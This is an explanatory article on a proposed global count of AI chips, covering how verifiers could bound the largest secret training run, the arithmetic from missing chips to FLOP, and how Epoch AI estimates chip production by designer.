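# Counting the world's AI chips and limiting the size of hidden training runs

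## What a global compute count is for

A global compute count, which some people call a census, records how many AI chips exist in the world, what types they are, who owns them and where they are. Its purpose is to limit secret AI development. Training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so if inspectors can account for nearly every such chip made, a secret project can use at most the missing ones. Nobody has yet done a full count. The idea comes from research on verification, the part of arms control that deals with how rival governments can check that each is keeping to an agreement.

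### Chips, FLOP and training runs

An AI chip is a processor for the large parallel calculations needed to train and run AI systems. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best-known kind, and Google designs its own, the TPU. Gaming computers contain GPUs too. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) distinguishes data-centre chips from gaming GPUs by their faster links to neighbouring chips.

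The links matter because developers spread a training run over many chips, which have to exchange results before the next step can begin. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. At each step, the developer's software runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run repeats this step with new batches thousands or millions of times.

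AI chips do arithmetic, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about a thousand trillion of these operations per second at its peak, in the number format developers commonly use for training.

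Even at that speed one chip gets nowhere. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 AI chips to train, according to an industry estimate in IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, a think-tank report. Keep 25,000 chips busy for three months and they do what a single chip would need more than 6,000 years to do. A developer can of course use fewer chips for longer, but on a tenth of the chips those three months become two and a half years, and by then competitors have moved on. The numbers have also grown a great deal since GPT-4. By early 2025 the leading developers were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, noted. (Theirs is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, and had not gone through formal peer review.)

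Chips differ in speed, so a simple count of chips would be misleading. The usual unit is therefore the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses a chip's computing power as a multiple of one H100's. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100e, and Nvidia's older A100 counts as roughly a third of one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, uses the unit to add up the various Nvidia chips that smugglers have taken into China. The measure is rough, because two chips with the same H100e value can have quite different memory and links to other chips, which affect how useful they are for a large training run.

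### Why a limit needs a check

Suppose several governments think that training runs above a certain size are dangerous, and agree to ban them or to allow them only after safety tests. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that is careful with its own AI systems still faces the hazards from a less careful rival's systems, and has also weakened its own industry. Shavit makes a similar point about companies and countries that would all prefer to test more and go slower, but may have no way of knowing whether their competitors are being equally careful. A limit on training runs is therefore of little use to anyone if a rival can train in secret.

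Shavit compares AI chips with nuclear technology. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, depending on how long they run and how they are configured. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 dealt with this by having inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what states did with the equipment. AI chips raise the same difficulty because, from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks just like one training a harmless model.

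The case for a global compute count is strongest when two or more states can each train advanced AI systems and none will limit its training simply because it trusts the others. Other states' hidden chips would matter less if the United States could control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this might be possible, though perhaps only in the short term, if export controls kept chips from US rivals and strong security kept anyone from stealing US models.

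### Known data centres and unknown ones

In the system Baker and colleagues describe, every organisation that owns or uses AI chips on a large scale, which they define as thousands of high-end chips for several months, first declares its chips and how it uses them. A verifier must then establish that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

An owner who declares a use may lie about the work, or may describe it truthfully and still break a rule. Undeclared work may run on chips the verifier knows about or on unknown chips. A compute count is for finding, or ruling out, large numbers of unknown chips. Checks for the other three cases take place at known data centres and rely on methods such as metering power, monitoring networks and re-running parts of a training run to see whether the results match.

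An unknown cluster could be in a secret building, but Baker and colleagues also consider undeclared chips inside a declared data centre, behind a door the inspectors never opened, and chips spread across many small sites that work together.

They also argue that a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a government that means to cheat will choose whichever check it is most likely to get past. Flawless monitoring of every declared data centre achieves little if the same government has 50,000 undeclared chips in a tunnel. Likewise, a perfect count of chips does not show what they are being used for. A government might also combine spare time on known chips with some unknown chips and stay below the threshold for both. A count comes close to being enough if states agree to cap the total computing power that each may own. A verifier then needs only the declarations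 of ownership and good evidence that they leave out no large cluster.

Scher and Thiergart would both track chips and look for large data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable because the chip supply chain is narrow. Large data centres are conspicuous, but a state that tried to hide one might well succeed, and improvements in distributed training increasingly allow many modest sites to act as one large one. Baker and colleagues reach much the same view. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements, since a government could build underground or under water, and they place more weight on following chips from factory to destruction, alongside whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage.

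### The accounting idea

The number of AI chips that anyone could be hiding is at most the number ever made, minus those that inspectors can confirm as destroyed and those they have located. Multiplying this maximum by the chips' speed, the time available and the share of peak speed that real training achieves gives the size of the largest training run that could go on in secret.

Inspectors can use a global count to limit the size of a hidden training run without finding the secret data centre or guessing where it is. They keep accounting for more of the world's AI chips until those still unaccounted for are too few to do much harm.

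The remainder is an upper limit on the number of hidden chips, and the true number may be far lower. Suppose a cloud company's server with eight AI chips fails, and a recycler shreds it without anyone recording the serial numbers. The factory's records still list eight chips that no inspector will ever find, even though nobody is hiding them. Now suppose a manager reports a working server as scrapped and sends it to a warehouse to join several thousand others. The evidence is the same in both cases, because eight chips were made, none can be located, and there is no proof that they were destroyed. A cautious verifier has to treat both sets of chips as possible contributions to a secret project, so poor record-keeping by honest owners raises the limit just as cheating does.

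Patterns in reported losses can help distinguish real losses from false reports. Ageing hardware should produce a few dead chips at every data centre. If a single owner reports that a large number of chips have been lost or destroyed beyond recognition, Shavit proposes that the verifier investigate whether the owner is lying.

The subtraction gives a true ceiling only if the starting total is complete. If a factory makes 10,000 chips without recording them, they are missing from both the total and the remainder, so the ceiling is 10,000 too low. The ceiling is also too low if someone forges a certificate of destruction or an owner shows inspectors the same chip twice. The proposals therefore place as much emphasis on monitoring production as on finding chips.

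### Why chips and not algorithms

AI chips are better suited to a global count than most goods because so few firms can make them. A handful of companies, including Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei, design most of the world's supply. Shavit reports that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or finer, which efficient AI training requires. Most leading AI chips also depend on high-bandwidth memory, a stacked type of memory that comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The plants that cut finished silicon wafers into dies and package them as chips are less concentrated, which Shavit considers a reason to guard the wafers and dies in transit between steps.

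The high price of AI chips also makes them easier to count. Baker and colleagues use a figure of $30,000 for one H100, and at that price owners tend to know how many they have. Most buyers are data-centre operators, who keep inventories anyway. Nvidia has publicly disclosed that it shipped four million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025. Epoch AI uses that disclosure to test its own estimates.

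Chips are much easier to count than the other ingredients of AI. Baker and colleagues compare the ingredients by how specialised each one is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Algorithms are fairly specialised, but they fit on a memory stick, as do many datasets. Electricity leaves a large physical trace, but factories and cities use it too, so a verifier accounting for all of it would have to pry into much that has nothing to do with AI. High-end chips are both specialised and bulky, at least in the quantities that matter.

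Counting chips stops being useful once a model has been trained, because its weights are just a file. Shavit concedes that people could copy an illegally trained model without detection and run it on consumer hardware. Algorithms also improve, so the same number of chips can produce a more capable model each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that holding everyone below a fixed level of capability forever is probably not feasible. They think verification can give governments oversight of the newest capabilities and time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This approach depends on the most advanced models continuing to need very large amounts of computation, and Shavit acknowledges that AI researchers disagree about whether they will.

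### From Shavit's proposal to Plan A

In March 2023 Shavit, then at Harvard, published "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?", a proposal for catching training runs that break agreed rules. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) The chip count was almost a by-product. In his scheme, each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The owner keeps records of every training run, and inspectors pick chips at random and check that the snapshots match the records. Inspectors can't pick a chip that isn't on their list, so the list has to be complete. Shavit therefore added a directory of who owns each chip, with monitoring at the factories and a chain of custody from there to the final buyer. If chips vanished along the way, the last holder would be responsible.

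He recognized the main gap, which was that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and governments might never locate many of them. Because of these chips, the system could not reliably detect training runs below a certain size. The Nvidia figures above give an idea of how much this problem has grown since.

Scher and Thiergart's report, dated November 2024 but circulated more widely from June 2025, puts locating chips first among its three example goals, and its check on large training runs builds on that goal. The report also points out that a simple version needs no new technology. If governments let them in, inspectors could count the chips in data centres and install cameras to make sure that none left. Baker and colleagues followed in July 2025 with the framework of declared and undeclared uses.

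A year later, the idea became the foundation of *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a complete policy scenario by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both sides can audit. How long the arrangement can safely last depends partly on how many chips remain missing, since a secret project with even a small stock would eventually make progress.

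Opinions differ on how hard the existing chips would be to find. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, calls finding them "only slightly harder" than controlling new production, and reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of them. Baker and colleagues were more cautious a year earlier. They wrote that existing chips "would be a challenge", though inspectors could perhaps verify the locations and owners of many of them after the fact.

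## How a count limits the largest hidden training run

AI Futures Project estimates that two governments could trace 98.5% of the world's AI chips. They would still need to know how many chips make up the other 1.5% and how large a model somebody could train on them. Subtracting the traced chips from the world total gives the number of chips left, and multiplication converts that number into the size of a training run. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the numbers that go into it.

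### The subtraction

The number of hidden chips has this upper limit:

hidden chips ≤ highest plausible production − chips verified as destroyed − chips verified as located

All quantities are in H100e. The verifier uses the highest plausible production figure because any chips the estimate missed could be in a covert project.

Suppose the world's factories have made 20 million H100e, give or take 5%, and inspectors have located 19.6 million. (This example ignores destroyed chips for simplicity.) At the central estimate, 0.4 million are missing. If the factories made 21 million, the most the estimate allows, 1.4 million are missing. Inspectors have ruled out the lowest production figures by finding more than 19 million chips, but the verifier is worried about the highest figures, because those leave the most chips missing.

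If better records narrow the uncertainty about production to 1%, the limit drops from 1.4 million to 0.6 million, even though inspectors have found no more chips. To get the same result through inspections alone, they would have to find another 800,000 chips. If true production was 20 million, there aren't that many left to find. Uncertainty about production can therefore matter more than the gap.

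Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) do a rough version of this subtraction with public data in *How to Catch a GPU*. They start from 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving about a million, which they take as an approximate bound on the largest hidden cluster. This is a useful first guess, but it corresponds to the central gap of 0.4 million in the example, not the upper limit. If the 20.2 million is 5% too low, another million chips are missing from the count and the bound doubles.

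The answer also depends on what it means to account for a chip. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. A verifier who required an address for every chip would have located about 3 million and have 17 million still to find. Nearly all of those are presumably in ordinary commercial use, and the catalogue was only meant to cover large facilities that appear in public sources. The figure of 15.7 million chips with known owners doesn't come from physical inspection either. Its source, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database, divides estimated sales among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, so an error in the sales estimate would also make the number of traced chips wrong.

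Timing is another source of error. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its vendor records the revenue, which happens on delivery to the immediate customer. That customer may be a firm that assembles servers, and the chip may not run in a data centre until weeks or months later. The headline figures exclude unsold chips in the vendor's warehouse.

These delays matter because the stock is growing quickly. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, or about 8% a month, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. For a stock of 20 million H100e growing at this rate, a production total dated one week later than the inspectors' list would make about 370,000 H100e look missing when they had only just left the factory. A production total dated a week too early would do more harm, because it could hide a real shortfall of the same size. The verifier therefore needs to use the same cut-off date for the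 production total and the inspectors' list, and to count the chips in warehouses and in transit on that date.

### Located chips must also be watched

Subtracting the located chips makes sense only if their owners cannot use them for forbidden training. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that every located chip sits in a monitored facility, with cameras, technical checks on what it runs and, at first, inspectors on site. Where these checks leave doubt, they assume the operator switches the hardware off and inspectors verify that it stays off. They expect this to be enough, largely because somebody can cut the power to a whole building as a last resort. However, they do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

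Imperfect monitoring is easy to add to the sum. If an owner can slip some fraction of the located chips' working time past the monitors, the capacity available for secret work becomes:

hidden capacity = hidden chips + (unmonitored fraction × located chips)

With 19.6 million located chips, an unmonitored fraction of 2% amounts to 392,000 H100e, about as much as the entire central gap in the example. A cheat could use this capacity without hiding any chips.

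### From chips to FLOP

The multiplication is:

largest run = hidden chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maximum that the chip's maker advertises, which for an H100 is about a thousand trillion, or 10^15, FLOP per second.

No real training run keeps up that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that they achieve. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an essay about the largest run that a US national project could manage, use 40%. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one H100e working for a year performs:

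10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

GPT-4 gives a rough test of the formula. If its 25,000 chips were A100s, each worth a third of an H100e, and they ran for three months, the formula gives 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is close enough for this purpose to Berg and Ho's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25.

A covert project with 500,000 H100e could therefore reach about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is almost 13 times the largest known run in Epoch AI's July 2026 summary, xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models have probably passed Grok 4. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal and speculative forum post, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the hidden run would still be nearly five times that.

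A year is a long time for one training run. Over the 100 days that Berg and Ho use, the same 500,000 H100e would produce 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about three and a half times the compute used to train Grok 4. Competition pushes commercial developers to finish quickly, but a covert project can take longer if an agreement is holding everyone else back. It is therefore sensible for the verifier to assume a year, and it may be sensible to assume longer.

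### The effect of 8-bit arithmetic

The figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 16 binary digits. Chips work faster on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 2 × 10^15. If the covert project could do all its training in 8-bit at the same utilisation, its 500,000 H100e would reach about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP in a year.

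Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at the major laboratories, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes the shift to them as partial. A real run would probably mix the two formats, so its speed would fall between theirs. A verifier who wants an upper limit should use the 8-bit speed.

The table applies both speeds to the earlier example, with 19.6 million H100e located out of an estimated 20 million.

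| Uncertainty in production | Most H100e that could be hidden | Largest one-year run, 16-bit | Largest one-year run, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 million | 5.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| ±1% | 0.6 million | 7.6 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| ±5% | 1.4 million | 1.8 × 10^28 | 3.5 × 10^28 |

Even if chip production were known exactly and 98% of chips were located, a hidden training run could be up to twenty times the size of Grok 4's, or ten times if the project trained in 16-bit arithmetic.

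The H100e unit can also understate a chip's capacity for 16-bit training. Epoch AI calculates H100e from a chip's 8-bit speed, or from its 16-bit speed if it has no 8-bit mode. A chip that matched the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but had no 8-bit mode would therefore count as half an H100e, even though it would contribute as much as an H100 to a 16-bit training run. If many of the missing chips were like this, the figures in the 16-bit column would be too low. The verifier can avoid the problem by keeping track of chip types and converting to FLOP at the end.

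### Why a real run would probably be smaller

The multiplication assumes that every hidden chip works on a single run for the whole period, which would be hard for a covert project to arrange. Half a million chips in one building would be conspicuous, so the project would probably spread them out. Scher and Thiergart think a state that had the chips could likely hide separate clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts. Half a million chips would fill a hundred such sites and draw about 600 megawatts.

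The sites would then have to train one model together. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes training across several data centres as less efficient than training in one. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. But this is weak evidence about what a determined government could do, because a government could lay dedicated cables between its sites. It would be rash to lower the ceiling a thousandfold because of this figure.

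Developers also need computing power for more than the final run. Berg and Ho mention scaling experiments and "derisking runs", which are smaller trials before the expensive attempt. They suggest that this work may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A covert team would have the same problems, and every month its chips spent on experiments would leave less time for the final run.

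The inputs are rough too. Berg and Ho say in one place that 27 million H100e could produce about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Their own assumptions of 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic give 1.9 × 10^29, which fits the 2 × 10^29 in the essay's opening. Reaching 3 × 10^29 would require about 65% utilisation. A ceiling of this kind is probably accurate to within a factor of about two, which is enough to distinguish 10^26 from 10^28 FLOP.

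### Fixed caps and shares of world compute

The formula can also show how many H100e could reach a training cap in a year of 16-bit work, by dividing the cap by 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would forbid training above a set size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

| Cap on a one-year run | Hidden H100e that would reach it | Share of a 20-million stock | Share of a 200-million stock |
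|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.0004% | 0.00004% |

With 8-bit arithmetic, the permitted numbers of chips are half as large. The number at the bottom of the table is only 80 H100s, which fit in ten ordinary eight-chip servers. Repeating GPT-4's training run in a year would take about 1,700 H100e, or roughly $50 million worth of chips at $30,000 each.

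A count of 20 million H100e that is accurate to within 1% could miss 200,000 of them. That is 25 times the number allowable under a cap of 10^26 and 2,500 times the number allowable under a cap of 10^24. No plausible improvement in counting would make it accurate enough for the lower cap, at least for chips already in circulation. Verifying a low cap therefore requires other evidence as well as the count, such as inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence.

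The same count does much better at limiting a rival's share of the world's computing power. OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A covert project with 1% would have a tenth of OpenAI's share or less. It would be a small competitor, although this comparison slightly overstates its disadvantage because OpenAI's share includes the chips that answer its customers' questions, and a covert project has no customers.

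Whether a 1% share is tolerable depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the signatories mainly fear that a rival will secretly overtake them, and they keep training large models themselves, a share that small leaves the rival well behind. If they think any model above a certain size is dangerous, the share doesn't matter, because training such a model takes a fixed amount of computing however many chips others own.

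As the stock of chips grows, the same percentage error in the count permits a larger hidden run. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, 20 million H100e becomes 200 million in about two and a half years. One percent of the stock is then 2 million H100e, and the hidden run it permits in a year rises from 2.5 × 10^27 to 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. To keep the limit at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the verifier would have to make the count ten times as accurate over the same period.

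In an open race this might not matter much. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a project with a constant 1% of world capacity would fall further behind the leaders for as long as that trend lasted. But people usually propose a count as part of an agreement that stops the leaders at a fixed size. A fixed percentage is least reassuring under such an agreement, because the covert project could keep growing.

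Growth in the world's chip stock can also help by shrinking the hidden share. If 400,000 H100e are hidden today and every new chip enters the count, that share falls from 2% to 0.2% by the time the stock reaches 200 million H100e. But the covert project can still do as much training as before, about 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

So far the uncertainty in production has been a single percentage. In practice a verifier adds up many estimates, one for each type of chip in each period, and the uncertainty in the total depends heavily on whether their errors are independent.

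A table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists 147,645 A100s for the first quarter of 2022, with a 90% range from 113,423 to 191,482. The top of that range is 30% above the central figure. Suppose the 20 million H100e are the sum of 16 equal batches, each uncertain by 30%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some batches are too high and others too low. The uncertainty of the total grows with the square root of the number of batches, so it is only four times that of one batch. That is 1.5 million H100e, or 7.5% of the total. If a shared mistake pushes all 16 batches the same way, the errors don't cancel, and the total could be 6 million too low.

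Estimates made with the same method are likely to share mistakes. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments by dividing revenue by an assumed average price. If the assumed price for one generation of chips is 10% too high, the count for that generation will be about 9% too low in every quarter, and adding more quarters of data will not reduce that percentage error.

One such discrepancy is in Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million that the company's chief executive announced. For the older Hopper generation, the estimate is slightly high, at 4.3 million against 4 million, so the total for the two generations is only about 2% short. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation or assumed Blackwell prices that were too high. The total shortfall is larger in H100e, because the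 undercounted Blackwells are the faster chips. The comparison was possible only because Nvidia had disclosed its own figures.

To catch a systematic error in the sales estimate, the verifier needs a second estimate from a different kind of evidence, such as factory records. If both estimates depend on the same assumption, comparing them won't reveal an error in that assumption.

Deliberate cheating also causes a systematic error. If a factory manager leaves 50 chips off the books every day, the omissions add up rather than cancel out. If the chips are H100s, about 18,000 would go missing in a year, more than twice the number needed to break a cap of 10^26. The shortfall would be far too small to show up in a sales estimate when output is several million chips a year.

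The verifier must also choose how much risk of underestimating the number of hidden chips to accept. There is a one-in-twenty chance that the real number is above the top of a 90% range. If the 5% uncertainty in the first example is a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve, reducing that chance to one in a hundred raises the limit on hidden chips from 1.4 million to 1.8 million. The higher limit still accounts only for the errors included in the model.

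### Who might hold the missing chips

The subtraction does not show who has the missing chips. They could be scattered among thousands of careless owners in fifty countries, or one government could be hiding them all in a tunnel. To estimate the worst its rival could be doing, a state has to assume that the rival has all of them. The rival will assume the same about that state, though they cannot both be right.

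Custody records, which show who held each chip and when, can divide the missing chips by last known holder. Suppose 400,000 H100e are missing and the records show that American companies last held 250,000 of them. China's government would still have reason to suspect those 250,000. The American government could subtract them from its estimate of what China might have, lowering the maximum to 150,000, provided it is satisfied that nobody shipped them there.

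The records help less with uncertainty about production. A chip that no factory recorded has no last known holder, so either side may suspect the other of having it. If production is known to within 5%, the records lower the American estimate of the Chinese maximum only from 1.4 million to 1.15 million. If production is known to within 1%, they lower it from 0.6 million to 0.35 million.

Public data give only a rough breakdown of the 4.5 million chips with no named corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 1.12 million belong to a category called China and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller known companies and unknown ones. In Epoch AI's database, the China category means official purchases by companies based in mainland China. It excludes smuggled chips by default, and the database does not record which country a chip is in, though these details matter most to a rival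 government.

### How a hidden stock changes over time

A count describes one date. Afterwards a hidden stock shrinks as chips fail and grows if the covert project obtains more:

next year's hidden stock = this year's hidden stock × (1 − yearly failure rate) + new hidden chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia data-centre chips typically last 3 to 6 years, which is equivalent to losing between a sixth and a third of the stock each year at a constant rate. A covert project would probably lose chips more slowly, because commercial owners retire working chips when better ones arrive, while a project with no other supply would keep them. This section uses a loss of 20% a year as an illustration.

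A stock of 500,000 H100e with no new supply falls to 400,000 after one year and about 160,000 after five. However long the project lasts, the chips provide at most 2.5 million chip-years of work (500,000 divided by the annual loss rate of 0.2), or about 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

With 50,000 new hidden H100e each year, the stock still shrinks at first, but it levels off at 250,000, where the new chips replace the ones that fail. The project can then run indefinitely, so there is no limit on its total training.

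Assuming a constant supply is optimistic, because world production is growing fast. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world stock grows from 20 million H100e to 52 million in a year, factories must have added at least 32 million. A hidden supply of 1% of new production would then be 320,000 H100e that year and about 830,000 the next. With that supply, a hidden stock of 500,000 would grow to 720,000 after one year and 1.4 million after two, even if it lost a fifth of its chips each year.

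For this reason, tracking new chips soon matters more than searching for old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if all new chips go into monitored facilities, inspectors need to search only for those that were already outside when the agreement began. But even near-perfect tracking may not be enough. If 0.1% of new chips escape, the hidden stock of 500,000 falls to about 430,000 over the first two years. It starts to rise in the third year because production grows rapidly, and the number of new chips that escape eventually exceeds the number of old chips that fail.

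## Estimating how many AI chips have been made

A count of missing chips has to start from the number of chips made, and nobody publishes that number. Outsiders estimate it from revenue, which most companies that sell AI chips must report to their shareholders. The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI's database of chip sales, which covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI puts their combined sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e.

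### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, split between computing and networking equipment. Epoch AI starts from the computing part, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services.

The next step is to divide the revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales this way, but its executives tell investors a lot about them. For the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, the company reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, its newest generation at the time.

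Dividing each model's revenue by its average price then gives the number of chips. Press reports and analysts' notes suggest that a B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, brought in between $33,000 and $42,000. At $37,000 each, $11 billion corresponds to about 297,000 chips. Nvidia's fiscal quarter ran from late October to late January, so roughly two-thirds of those chips, or 198,000, belong to the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI published a figure of 201,198 for that quarter.

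The price is the weakest part of the calculation. Large customers negotiate discounts that outsiders can't see. Nvidia also sells some of its GPUs inside complete servers, so part of its "computing" revenue pays for other hardware. An eight-GPU server costs about 38% more than its GPUs alone.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates when he said that the company had earned $100 billion from four million Hopper chips outside China, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper revenue was closer to $126 billion, which implies five million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. It assumes prices closer to $30,000, partly because of Huang's statement. Epoch AI later fixed a software error that had made its prices too high. The fix pushed its Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosed total, so it raised its price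 assumptions, and the count ended up almost where it had been.

The close match on Hopper therefore comes partly from fitting the prices to the answer. The Blackwell estimate, which was 15% below Nvidia's figure, is probably a better indication of how wrong the method can be.

Huang's totals also leave out China. Nvidia made slower versions of its chips for Chinese buyers to comply with US export rules, and these made up around 15% of its sales while they were legal. The only outside check on estimates of how many were made is other people's estimates. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for the H20, one of the slower versions, add up to about 963,000 for 2024, and analysts quoted by Reuters said roughly a million. The agreement is reassuring, although the analysts may have used much the same evidence as Epoch AI.

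### The other five designers

Google designs its TPUs in outline, and Broadcom, an American chip company, completes the physical design and orders production from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most advanced chips. Custom processors made up 65% to 70% of Broadcom's $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Meta, the other large customer for these processors, spent about $1 billion. Epoch AI attributes the rest, $7 billion to $7.5 billion, to Google.

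TPUs have no public price, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A TPU v7 costs roughly $5,000 to make. Google pays $12,500 per chip if Broadcom's margin is 60%, and $10,000 if it is 50%. Epoch AI considers both margins plausible, but the same revenue implies 25% more chips at the lower margin.

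Dividing up Broadcom's revenue is also getting harder. Its AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company has also started shipping chips for OpenAI.

A mistake about which TPUs Google was buying can matter more than a mistake about how many. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model after experts told it that Google moves to each new generation faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised their estimated total computing power by 36%.

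Estimates from indirect evidence can be far off, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI originally estimated about 2.5 million chips, based on satellite analysis of two large data centres and analysts' views on what share of the chips those data centres held. A note in Epoch AI's table of January 2026 reads "Relatively confident that total Trainium2 shipments were >2M". About a week later, Amazon told investors that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.1 million chips too high, or about 730,000 H100e, and Epoch AI would have had no way to find the mistake if Amazon had not disclosed its figure.

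AMD has disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it normally combines their revenue with that of ordinary server processors. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes AI chips made up 25% to 40% of the combined revenue.

The estimate for Huawei relies on analysts' figures rather than a revenue model. For 2025 output, these range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips, which may include only chips made entirely within China, to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI settles on about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That range is much narrower than the spread among its sources, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

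Chips made by Cambricon, a small Beijing company, are the easiest to count. Cambricon reported in its annual report that it produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips for other devices from the sales figure, which leaves 110,000 AI chips, or about 29,000 H100e. If Nvidia published production and sales figures for each of its chip models, most of the work described above would be unnecessary.

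### The world total and its error

The table gives each designer's approximate share of the 20 million H100e and an example of how uncertain the quarterly estimates are. Epoch AI published Nvidia's share. The other shares are rough calculations from Epoch AI's unit and revenue figures, and Google's is mostly what remains after subtracting the others.

| Designer | Share of H100e sold through 2025 | Example chip | Estimated sales | Published 90% range |
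|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Over 60% | H100 and H200 | 791,000 in Q3 2024 | 676,000–930,000 |
| Google | 15–25% | TPU v5e | 358,000 in Q3 2024 | 216,000–535,000 |
| AMD | About 6% | MI300X | 94,000 in Q3 2024 | 75,000–119,000 |
| Amazon | About 5% | Trainium2 | 300,000 in all of 2024 | None |
| Huawei | About 4% | Ascend 910C | 12,500 in Q3 2024 | 6,250–25,000 |
| Cambricon | About 0.2% | Siyuan 590 | 25,000 in all of 2024 | None |

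Epoch AI says that most of its 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction from the estimate. Among the ranges based on a proper model, Nvidia's are the narrowest, running from about 15% below the estimate to about 18% above it.

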